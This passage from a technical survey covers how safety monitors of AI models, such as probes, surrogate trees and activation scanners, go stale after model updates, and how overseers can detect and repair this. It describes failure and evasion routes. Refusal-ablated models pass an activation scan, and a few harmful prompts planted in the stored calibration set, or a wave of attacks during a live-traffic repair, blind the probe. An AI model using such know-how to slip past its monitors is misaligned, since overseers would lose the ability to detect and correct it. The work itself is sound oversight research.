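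| Stream | Kappa, never retrained | Kappa, STUDD | Kappa, labelled detector | Labels, STUDD | Labels, labelled detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt change | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 19% | 19% |
| Posture | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 4% | 6% |
| Bike rentals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 6% | 35% |
| Poker hands | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 2% | 78% |
| Gas sensors | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 43% | 139% |

Over all 19 streams, STUDD's average rank for accuracy was 6.97 out of 10, where 1 is best. The labelled detector averaged 4.34, and a classifier that was never retrained averaged 7.82. STUDD ranked much better on labels used, averaging 3.50 against 6.24 for the labelled detector, even though these counts leave out the labels the labelled detector needs to measure errors. On the bike stream, STUDD never raised an alarm, and the classifier stayed almost useless throughout.

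This kind of miss is expected when the teacher is frozen, because the student and teacher are then both fixed functions of the input, and their disagreement rate can change only if the inputs change. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the teacher becomes wrong and the student still matches it as closely as before.

When the teacher model is still learning, its answers change, and comparing them with a frozen student's answers detects this directly. The overseer can also respond to an alarm easily, because the current model can label as many inputs as the overseer wants for training a new student. But an alarm is now ambiguous, because a change in either the inputs or the teacher can cause it.

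The disagreement rate may also never settle. With as much churn as Schaul and colleagues measured in DoubleDQN, a detector set to notice a rise from 3% to 9% would go off almost at once and keep going off. One way to avoid this is to replace the 0s and 1s with the estimated value lost by taking the tree's action, $V(s) - Q(s,a)$. ADWIN can use these losses once they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Nobody seems to have tested this on an agent during training.

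### Separating a changed model from changed inputs

Write $d(f, D)$ for the explanation's disagreement rate with model $f$ on inputs $D$. If the model changes from $f$ to $f'$ while the live inputs change from $D$ to $D'$, the total rise splits into two parts:

$$d(f', D') - d(f, D) = \underbrace{d(f', D') - d(f, D')}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{d(f, D') - d(f, D)}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Suppose the live disagreement rate has gone from 3% to 9%. The overseer runs the old checkpoint on a sample of the new inputs and finds that the tree disagrees with it 5% of the time. Then 2 points of the rise come from the inputs and 4 from the model. With an agent, this split needs care because the new model's actions may have changed the inputs.

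Replaying a reference set of stored states at every checkpoint isolates the effect of changes to the model. Suppose the tree disagreed with the old robot on 60 of 2,000 stored states and disagrees with the new one on 180. If the model is deterministic, the increase on those states is certain, and the only doubt is how well they represent live ones. The overseer can measure this increase before the update goes live, whereas ADWIN would need hundreds of live decisions from the updated robot to detect a change.

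Live disagreements can reveal failures in situations that the reference set doesn't contain, such as a retrained robot's visits to a new loading bay. So if the live rate rises and the reference rate doesn't, the overseer shouldn't assume the users caused the rise. They should run the old checkpoint on the new inputs, as above, and add some of those inputs to the reference set.

### Comparing activations directly

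For probes and dictionaries that don't predict an output, an overseer might instead measure how far the activations have moved. Hinder and colleagues prove that a stream has drift exactly when its data depend statistically on time. In principle, the overseer could therefore train a classifier to tell old activations from new ones on the same prompts, and accuracy above chance would show that the activations had changed. But the classifier would also detect changes that don't affect the monitor.

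Similarity indices, by contrast, can miss changes that make a monitor stale. Linear CKA, for example, would stay at exactly 1 through the 30° rotation that spoiled the frozen probe in the two-activation example.

Glen Messenger's scanner AMS, described in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measures something closer to what a safety probe uses. It runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model, such as one about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the two average activations, projects each prompt onto it, and calculates

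$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sqrt{\left((\sigma^+)^2 + (\sigma^-)^2\right)/2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the harmful (+) and benign (−) prompts. It repeats this for prompt injection and for refusal. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, and a value below 2 suggests that it has no safety training. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, so an overseer could easily run it on every checkpoint.

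Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models, setting the limits for each model from the other 13. It classified 10 correctly. Two of the four errors are debatable. In one, the scanner flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is supposed to have safety training but complied with 95% of harmful requests. In the other, it rated a modified Llama model as worse than its label, and that model complied with 93%.

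The other two errors were real misses. One was a version of Gemma-2-9B edited to remove its refusals, which complied with every harmful request but had a separation of 4.54, almost the same as the original's 4.66. The other was DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama model that complied with 97% of requests but had a separation of 5.45. Neither model could be detected at any layer.

AMS can also compare a model with a stored baseline, which is more relevant after an update. To pass, the model's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the old one, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%. Messenger counts the edited Gemma model as caught because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 in some middle layers. But at the layer with the best separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model would pass under the stated limits. This comparison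 also missed DarkIdol.

Moving the similarity limit wouldn't solve the problem. A cosine of 0.83 is an angle of 34°, and Tsatsos found that some frozen probes still ranked prompts well even after distillation had rotated the safe-to-unsafe direction by up to 35°. The two studies used different prompts and models, but a rotation of this size seems to be compatible with either a harmless update or the loss of all refusals. The measurements are also noisy, with only 16 pairs. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept, the 95% confidence interval for the separation included the pass limit of 3.5. AMS may be a useful quick screen for models that lack safety training altogether, but a pass is little evidence that a particular probe still works.

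### Delay, false alarms and repeated looks

An overseer who keeps repeating an ordinary test will eventually get a false alarm. Suppose a model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, and the overseer tests each one on fresh inputs with a 1% chance of a false alarm. After 30 days and 144 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{144}$, or about 76%. The confidence levels quoted for the Drift Detection Method and ADWIN also apply to only one check at a time.

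Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated yes-or-no data. They recalculated an ordinary lower confidence bound, with a 10% error rate, as each item arrived. The fraction of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. The usual correction is to divide the allowed error among the tests, but this soon makes the tests very weak. If the $i$-th test's share is proportional to $1/i^2$ and the shares add up to 1%, the 144th test is allowed an error probability of only about three in ten million.

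Their solution was a confidence sequence, a range that the overseer can recalculate after every item. With a chosen probability, the range contains the true value at every step, so checking more often doesn't weaken this guarantee. The method calculates an upper bound on the original error rate and a running lower bound on the live one. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance set by the user. In one test, on images of handwritten digits with various corruptions, the tolerance was 10 percentage points, and only shifting and distorting the digits consistently set off the alarm. The method needs true labels for live data, which the model supplies when the data is a stream of disagreements.

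An e-process does the same job with a single running number. It starts at 1 and measures the evidence against a hypothesis, such as "the disagreement rate is still at most 3%". If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the overseer decides to stop. It follows from a result called Ville's inequality that the chance of its ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To test 3% against 9%, multiply the number after each item by

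$$L_t = \begin{cases} 0.09/0.03 = 3 & \text{if the tree and the model disagree,} \\ 0.91/0.97 \approx 0.938 & \text{if they agree.} \end{cases}$$

If the true rate is 3%, the average multiplier is $0.03 \times 3 + 0.97 \times 0.938 = 1$, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If the tree disagrees with the model on 10 of the first 100 items after an update, the evidence is $3^{10} \times (0.91/0.97)^{90} \approx 189$. That is above 100, so the overseer can reject the hypothesis with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, even if they checked the evidence after every item.

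*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of test to two versions of a language model. It gives both versions the same prompts, scores the responses for a chosen behaviour, and accumulates evidence that the scores differ by more than a tolerance. The prompts have to be new each time, because an overseer who replays the same 100 items at the next checkpoint and multiplies the results into the running product counts the same evidence again.

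The 1% limit above also covers only one update. An overseer who starts a new e-process at each of 144 updates could still expect up to 1.44 false alarms a month. And if a provider changes the model without notice, nobody knows when to start. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, deal with both problems by starting a new e-process at every item and adding them all together. The overseer doesn't have to store them separately, because the total follows a simple rule:

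$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

If the total is 40, a disagreement raises it to $3 \times 41 = 123$, while an agreement lowers it to $0.938 \times 41 \approx 38.5$. The alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. Shin and colleagues prove that if nothing changes, the average number of items before a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these are the first detectors with a proven bound on false alarms of this kind for many problems where the form of the data's distribution is unknown.

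Under this rule, an overseer can also make false alarms much rarer by accepting a moderately longer delay. Once the rate is 9%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.041 per item, so the delay is roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/0.041$ items. The delay is about 170 items if false alarms must be at least 1,000 items apart and about 280 if they must be at least 100,000 apart, so making them a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by about two-thirds.

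These delays are short partly because the detector is given the two rates to compare. If the rate rises only to 5%, evidence for 9% tends to shrink, and the alarm may take a very long time to sound. Shin and colleagues address this by averaging several detectors tuned to different rates, which keeps the same guarantee. With a threshold of 1,000, an equally weighted average of a detector tuned to 5% and one tuned to 9% would detect a rise to 5% after about 1,300 items. It would detect a rise to 9% about 16 items later than the 9% detector alone.

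The overseer may not know the original rate either. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) doesn't require it. The method calculates one confidence sequence forwards from the start of the stream and another backwards from the newest item. If the two ranges don't overlap, this indicates that the rate has changed. The expected detection delay is shorter for larger changes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to cases like this, in which the same distributions are possible before and after the change.

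Tests like these can still fail if disagreements come in clusters. The guarantee for the 3% test requires each new item to have at most a 3% chance of disagreement, given everything before it. A robot that makes ten decisions a second doesn't satisfy this, because a tree that is wrong about one decision will probably be wrong about the next few. Five disagreements in a row multiply the evidence by 243, although they may all come from one awkward corner. To avoid counting such clusters, the overseer can use one randomly chosen decision from each journey. If the robot makes 500 journeys a day, collecting the 170 items needed to detect a rise to 9% would take about eight hours.

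## How far staleness can be bounded between checks

A stream of disagreements shows what has already gone wrong. An overseer may also need to decide in advance how many updates to allow before the next audit, or a developer may tell the overseer only how far training was allowed to move the model. In both cases the overseer needs a bound, meaning the lowest accuracy the monitor could have, given its accuracy on the old model and a limit on how much the model has changed.

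### Adding two disagreement rates

Let $d_D(g, f)$ be the share of inputs from the distribution $D$ on which a surrogate tree $g$ and a model $f$ give different outputs. If the tree differs from the new model $f'$ on some input, then either the tree differs from the old model there or the old model differs from the new one. Otherwise all three would agree. So

$$d_D(g, f') \le d_D(g, f) + d_D(f, f').$$

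If a tree disagrees with the old robot in 4% of states, and the update changes the robot's action in 3% of states, the tree disagrees with the new robot in at most 7%. Disagreement reaches 7% when the two sets of states don't overlap. It can fall as low as 1% if all the changes occur in states where the tree already disagreed with the robot, and they make the robot's action match the tree's.

The second term doesn't involve the tree, so a developer can measure it once for everyone who has built a surrogate. The terms for successive updates add up. If each update changes at most 0.5% of actions, a tree that starts out disagreeing with the agent on 4% of actions will disagree on at most 7% after six updates. With policy churn of 9% per update, as in DoubleDQN, a single update raises the bound to 13%. Adding up many updates also overstates the total change, because an agent often returns to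 its old actions. Comparing the newest checkpoint directly with the one the tree copied avoids this overcount.

All three rates must refer to the same inputs. If the 4% comes from last year's journeys and the 3% from this year's, their sum doesn't bound the third rate.

### How many inputs to audit

In practice both rates are estimates. Estimating one rate to within a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent inputs, by Hoeffding's inequality. If each rate has a one-point margin, the bound rises from 7% to 9%. For both margins to hold together with 95% confidence, each may fail only 2.5% of the time, so each audit needs about 21,900 inputs.

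An overseer who can run the new model should compare it directly with the tree. One audit of 18,400 inputs then estimates their disagreement rate to within one percentage point, with no further margin to add.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more inputs than necessary when disagreements are rare. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents an alternative, the kl inequality, which is never looser and is much tighter when the rate is near zero. If the observed rate is 3%, about 2,600 inputs are enough to bound the true rate to within one percentage point of it.

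Checking several quantities at once takes surprisingly few extra labelled examples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies whether a correction to a language model's confidence scores still works on a new kind of task. The audit estimates 14 averages, seven for each of two tasks. For a five-point margin on all of them, it needs 1,266 labelled examples per task, compared with 738 for a single average.

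### From a training limit to a bound

Some training methods limit how far an update may move a model's output probabilities. They usually measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old model takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the new one with probability $q(a)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The overseer needs a different quantity, the total variation, which is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between the two models:

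$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

Pinsker's inequality connects them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)/2}.$$

With a KL of 0.02 nats per decision, the total variation is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. This bound can be almost exact. If a robot used to brake 50% of the time in some state and now brakes 60% of the time, the KL is 0.0204 nats and the total variation is exactly 0.1.

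The tree predicts one action in each state, and the new model's probability of taking that action is at most 0.1 lower than the old model's. A tree that disagreed with the old model 4% of the time therefore disagrees with the new one at most 14% of the time. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses an equivalent reading, in which the two models' random choices can be paired to match with probability at least 0.9. Under that pairing, the models disagree at most 10% of the time, which is the disagreement between models used in the first bound.

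This result depends on which states the KL is measured over. The theoretical guarantee in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses the largest KL in any state, which is hard to compute when there are many states, so practical methods limit the average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) show in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that the bound still holds when the KL is averaged. If the KL averages 0.02 nats over the states the old model visits, the total variation averages at most 0.1 over those states. The 14% therefore applies to states like those in the old model's logs.

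The average divergence can be small even when the divergence in a particular state is large. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* by putting all of the divergence into one rare context. For example, if the KL is 1 nat in 2% of states and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.02 nats, but in those 2% of states Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of up to 0.71.

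The argument also assumes that the model picks its actions at random with the stated probabilities. If an agent instead always takes its most probable action, its behavior can change completely even when the KL is tiny. Suppose it gives braking a probability of 51% and swerving 49%, and an update reverses those figures. The KL is only 0.0008 nats, but the agent now always swerves where it used to always brake.

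An overseer also can't bound the total change in a model by adding up the KL values of successive updates. If the robot's probability of braking goes from 50% to 60% and then to 70%, the two updates have KLs of 0.020 and 0.023 nats, which sum to 0.043, but the KL from the first model to the last is 0.087. Total variation can be added this way, because the sum is never less than the total variation between the first and last models. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) uses this property to relate three policies, converting each KL with Pinsker's inequality. At 0.02 nats per update, the resulting bound on total variation is 0.1 after one update, 0.2 after two, and 1 after ten, which is the largest value total variation can have.

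### A hundred decisions in a row

A robot's hundredth decision depends on where the first 99 have taken it, and small changes can accumulate. Within one journey, unlike across updates, KL does add up. If every decision contributes 0.02 nats, $t$ decisions contribute $0.02t$, and applying Pinsker's inequality to the total gives $\sqrt{0.02t/2} = 0.1\sqrt{t}$. If the tree disagreed with the old robot 4% of the time at every step, its disagreement with the new robot at decision $t$ is at most

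$$0.04 + 0.1\sqrt{t}.$$

This covers both the changed actions and the different states they lead to. It requires the KL from old model to new, averaged over the states the old model reaches at each step. If the training log has the KL from new model to old, it has to be averaged over the new model's states instead.

The table compares three ways to bound the total variation between the old and new robots' journeys. The last column uses the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends once the KL reaches 2 nats.

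| Decisions | Total KL (nats) | Adding 0.1 per decision | Pinsker on the total | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

After 100 decisions, Pinsker's bound is 1, which would be true of any two robots. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1, but here it is 0.93, which is hardly more useful. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the real journeys may still be almost identical, but the training limit can't guarantee that.

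Language models make far more decisions than this, because each token is a decision. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the length of the response in place of the length of the journey used here. Keeping the total variation over a 4,096-token response within 0.1 would require an average KL of at most about 0.000005 nats per token.

Li and colleagues bound the error in the reward estimate that training relies on, for a response of that length with a limit of 0.0001 nats per token. The classical bound is 1,677, while their own best bounds are 4.1 and 8.2, depending on what else is known about the two models. Even these are larger than the true reward, which is at most 1.

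Changes early in a response matter most because they affect everything after them. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens and also limits the drift accumulated so far. If a developer enforces a limit on accumulated drift, an overseer can use it directly in Pinsker's inequality without multiplying a per-token limit by thousands of tokens.

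### The norm bound for a probe

A probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, so if an update moves the activation vector from $h$ to $h'$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot (h' - h) = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h' - h \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the probe's direction. Since a cosine is never above 1,

$$|\text{change in score}| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h' - h \rVert.$$

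The bound is exact when the activations move along $w$ and loosest when they move at right angles to it. In the earlier two-activation example, $w = (1, -1)$ has length 1.41. Adding 2 to both activations moves them a distance of 2.83, so the bound allows the score to change by 4, although the score stays the same.

Shire and Kim measured the length and direction of the movement in their LoRA runs on Mistral-7B. They averaged the activations of benign prompts before and after training and took the difference in standardized units, dividing each activation by its standard deviation on the probe's original training prompts. Their safety data included HH-harmless, conversations meant to teach a model to avoid harm. The table shows how far the average benign score moved for a probe with $w$ of length 1, and how many times larger the norm bound is.

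| Training data | Steps | Length of shift | Cosine to probe | Movement of score | Bound is too large by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 | 17 times |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.3 | 18 times |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | 25 times |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.2 | 22 times |
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | about 770 times |
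| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | about 330 times |

Because the bound is 17 times too large, it is useless for setting an alarm. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising every benign score by 0.2 increased the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.7%. The bound would allow a rise of 3.4, which could push the rate as high as 86%.

The length of the activation shift doesn't even correctly rank the runs by how far the score moved. The activations moved further after 25 steps on Alpaca than after 400 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the score moved only about a thirtieth as far.

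Random directions are a poor guide to how safety training moves activations, so an overseer can't rely on them to tighten the bound. Mistral's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction has an average cosine of only 0.012 with the probe, ignoring sign, and falls below 0.035 in 97.5% of cases. All of the safety runs in the table exceeded 0.035. In the first row, that limit would have allowed a movement of at most 2.1, but the actual movement was 3.5. Some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the evaluation, but Shire and Kim found no such overlap for PKU-SafeRLHF, which also exceeded the limit.

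These figures describe the average benign prompt. Individual prompts can shift further, and a bound on the average does not limit how much the scores spread out, which was an important part of the threshold failures. A guarantee about every prompt would require a bound on the largest shift.

Anyone who has both sets of activations can calculate $w \cdot (h' - h)$ exactly, so the norm bound is only needed when the overseer knows only a limit on the length of $h' - h$. That could happen if a developer penalizes large movements of the activations during training and reports the largest one, but keeps the activations private.

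### Inputs the bound doesn't cover

A bound from a reference set or from old logs covers the states in them. Once an updated robot acts for itself, it may spend its time elsewhere. Achiam and colleagues bound how far the distribution of visited states can move, using the average total variation between the two policies on the old states:

$$\mathrm{TV}(d^{\text{new}}, d^{\text{old}}) \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average TV between the policies}.$$

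The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later states less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each state counts 1% less than the one before it, and the multiplier is 99. In the first example, where 3% of the robot's actions change, the right-hand side is 2.97, so the bound doesn't rule out the new robot visiting an entirely different set of states. The tree's 7% limit still holds on the old states. To learn how well the tree does on the states the new robot visits, the overseer has to collect them, preferably in a simulator.

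Even a large sample can miss rare events. If an audit of 18,400 inputs finds no case in which the robot takes a forbidden action and the tree predicts a safe one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.016% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million decisions a day would have about 160 such cases daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent checks with no failures.

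A low overall disagreement rate can also hide the failure of a whole category. If the overall rate is at most 7%, the rate within a category that makes up 20% of the inputs could be as high as 35%, and in any category that makes up 7% or less, the tree could be wrong every time. Bounding the rate in each category requires a separate sample from each. To estimate the rates in 20 categories to within one point, with 95% confidence in all of them together, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 33,400 inputs per category, or almost 670,000 in total. It is usually more sensible to accept wider margins and draw most of the sample from the categories where a mistake would do the most harm.

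### Why unlabelled scores can't certify calibration

Some probes output a probability instead of a score. Such a probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often prompts are harmful, so that three-quarters of the prompts it rates at 75% are harmful. Updating the model can ruin this calibration, and an overseer might hope to check or correct the probabilities using only the new scores on unlabelled traffic.

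Here is a case in which that can't work. A probe gives 1,000 prompts a probability of 50% each, and half of them are harmful, so it is calibrated. After an update, it gives 500 of them 25% and the other 500 75%. The labels could fall in either of two ways:

| New probability | Prompts | Harmful, if the probe improved | Harmful, if the probe reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| 75% | 500 | 375 | 125 |

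In the first case, the probe is still calibrated and has become more informative. In the second, each probability is wrong by 50 points, and the probe ranks the prompts backwards. Every score is the same in both cases, before and after the update, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab use the same pair of probabilities to prove that calibration error can be either 0 or 50 points when scores and accuracy gaps between tasks are equal.

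They also prove that no correction based on unlabelled data can always work. Suppose all the new inputs look the same, and either a quarter or three-quarters of them are positive. Any procedure receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same probability $q$. Its error is $|q - 0.25|$ in one case and $|q - 0.75|$ in the other, and the larger of these is at least 25 percentage points. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous study of probes for a vision-language model's errors similarly concludes that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every update.

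Accuracy has the same problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a classifier's accuracy on new data can't be determined from unlabelled inputs without some assumption about how the data have changed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit on per-class guarantees.

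The most common assumption is that the inputs have changed but the chance that a given input is positive has not. Under this assumption, labelled old data can stand in for new data if the overseer gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. But as Afrin and Shihab point out, this works only if the score is a fixed function of the input. A model update changes that function, so the old scores no longer show what the probe would do now.

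A reference set of labelled prompts avoids much of this difficulty, because the overseer can run the prompts through the new model and measure the monitor's calibration directly. The result may not hold for live traffic that differs from those prompts.

Labels make a guarantee possible, but it may be too weak to use. Afrin and Shihab built a certificate that rejects a correction only when its calibration error must be above 10 points. In simulations where nearly every correction was that bad, the certificate never wrongly rejected one, but it detected none of the failures with 256 labels per task and only 13% of them with 1,024. A correction that passes could therefore easily be bad.

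## Repairing a monitor after an update

Once checks show that a probe is stale, the overseer has to decide how much of it to replace. The easiest repair is to change a single number, the alarm threshold, and the one that takes the most work is to train a new probe on labelled data.

| Repair | What changes | What the overseer needs | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | The alarm threshold | Stored benign prompts | A damaged ranking |
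| Restandardize | The mean and spread used to scale each activation | Stored prompts with the same share of harmful ones as the probe's training set | Changes that mix activations together |
| Realign | The activations that reach the probe | The same unlabelled prompts run through both models | Information the update removed, and often the false-positive rate |
| Refit | The whole probe | Labelled prompts | Information the update removed |

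### Re-setting the threshold

To set a new threshold, the overseer runs stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and picks the lowest threshold at which the probe flags at most 1% of them. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the update turned every score $s$ into $1.1s + 0.5$, the threshold would move from 2.33 to $1.1 \times 2.33 + 0.5 = 3.06$. The probe would again flag 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

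Shire and Kim tried this in the nine cells of their first phase. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target when they reused the benign prompts that had set the original threshold, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times when they used fresh prompts from the same source. These are averages over many random splits. The rate after a single re-set on 1,000 prompts varies more, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so it could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

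A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. On one dataset, the update to Mistral-7B raised the false-positive rate to 15% and detection to 79%. Resetting the threshold then lowered detection to 35%, below the 40% measured before the update. The five-point drop comes from a slightly worse ranking, which no threshold can fix. For the other updates, detection stayed close to its old level or rose above it.

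The overseer has to keep the prompts themselves, since their old scores don't apply to the new model. The prompts also have to come from the population used to set the original threshold. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that matching on traffic from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

Only trusted people should be able to add prompts to the stored set. If ten of the 1,000 prompts are harmful and have very high scores, they take up the whole 1% allowance, and the threshold rises above every benign prompt's score. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine cells, five such prompts were enough to lower detection by 10 points.

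An overseer without stored benign prompts might instead use live traffic to set the threshold, so that the same share of prompts sets off the alarm as before the update. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays constant, so a wave of attacks during the repair would make the monitor catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the probe flags 4 of them along with 10 benign prompts. After the update, the overseer sets the threshold to allow 14 alarms again. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts are now harmful, the probe should flag about 20 of them, but the threshold allows only 14 alarms in total. In Shire and Kim's test of this case, the probe caught 20% to 23% of harmful prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, compared with 37% to 42% before the update. When a quarter of the traffic was harmful, it caught at most 5%.

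### Re-estimating means and spreads

Many probes scale each activation before they weight it. If activation $j$ has mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ over the training prompts, the score is

$$s = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j} + b.$$

Restandardization re-estimates every $m_j$ and $s_j$ on the updated model and keeps the weights and the threshold. It can exactly undo a shift or a stretch of individual activations. Shire and Kim re-estimated these values by running the probes' original training prompts, half of them harmful, through the updated models. The false-positive rate was then between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Across seven of the updates, re-estimating the means alone achieved about three-quarters of the improvement.

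Live traffic is plentiful and needs no labels, but it is mostly benign, so estimating the new means from it can ruin the monitor even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a probe reads one activation, with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Over a training set with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.80. An alarm threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of benign prompts, becomes $(2.33 - 1.5)/1.80 = 0.46$ on the standardized scale.

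Now the overseer re-estimates the mean and standard deviation on traffic that is 1% harmful, and gets 0.03 and 1.04. The standardized threshold is still 0.46, but it now corresponds to an activation of $0.03 + 0.46 \times 1.04 = 0.51$. About 30% of benign prompts exceed that.

In Shire and Kim's experiments, restandardizing on such traffic gave false-positive rates of 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis 2.0, and 22 and 24 times on WildGuardMix, their other dataset. Using only benign prompts had the same effect. In eight of the nine cells, either choice was worse than leaving the probe unchanged. The rates may have been higher on WildGuardMix because the probes separated the classes better there. In the example, moving the harmful mean from 3 to 2 lowers the share of benign prompts flagged from about 30% to about 16%. A reference set with too many harmful prompts instead makes the monitor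 miss attacks.

Restandardization treats each activation separately, so it can fail even with the right prompts. If an update swapped $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the earlier two-activation example, the restandardized probe would rank every benign prompt above every harmful one.

### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Realignment can undo a swap, because it lets every new activation contribute to every old one. The overseer runs the same prompts through both models, which gives pairs of old activations $h_i$ and new activations $h'_i$, and fits a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ that turn the new ones back into the old:

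$$\min_{A,\,c} \sum_i \lVert A h'_i + c - h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2.$$

The old probe then takes $Ah' + c$ as input instead of $h'$. This version is called a ridge map, after the penalty $\lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$ that stops the map from fitting noise. The alternative is an orthogonal (Procrustes) map, which can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them.

The prompts need no labels, and one map serves every probe at the same layer. But the overseer has to save the old activations or keep the old checkpoint. They may also need many prompts, because $A$ contains almost 17 million numbers when there are 4,096 activations per prompt. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) carried probes between entirely different models, which is probably harder than carrying them between two versions of one model. For a model with 5,120 activations, raising the number of pairs from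 about 5,000 to 76,000 raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873.

Duan tested five options, ordered from least to most demanding: no change, realignment, score calibration, a small probe trained on a few labels, and full retraining. Each stale probe got the least demanding option that either recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or brought its AUROC back above 0.70. Of the 216 cells tested, 54 for each monitor, 105 had probes that weren't stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probes in the other 111.

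The personal-data probes needed repair most often, in 51 of their 54 cells. Fine-tuning had lowered their AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realignments brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The probes for harmful requests needed repair in 27 cells and returned to at least 0.954, compared with 0.951 originally. As controls, Duan tried random orthogonal maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs. Both made the probes much worse, so the recovery depended on matching each prompt with itself.

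The rule for success is lenient. A probe that fell from 0.90 to 0.68 would count as repaired at 0.71, after recovering only 14% of its loss. The results for personal data and harmful requests are far above that minimum, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the lenient rule. Dingeto's nine successful realignments, each fitted on about 7,000 pairs, also support the conclusion. But Shire and Kim describe some contrary evidence from an anonymous study that followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap, but the realigned probe sometimes did worse than a refit probe, or even worse than the frozen one.

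### Why a realigned probe can still raise too many or too few alarms

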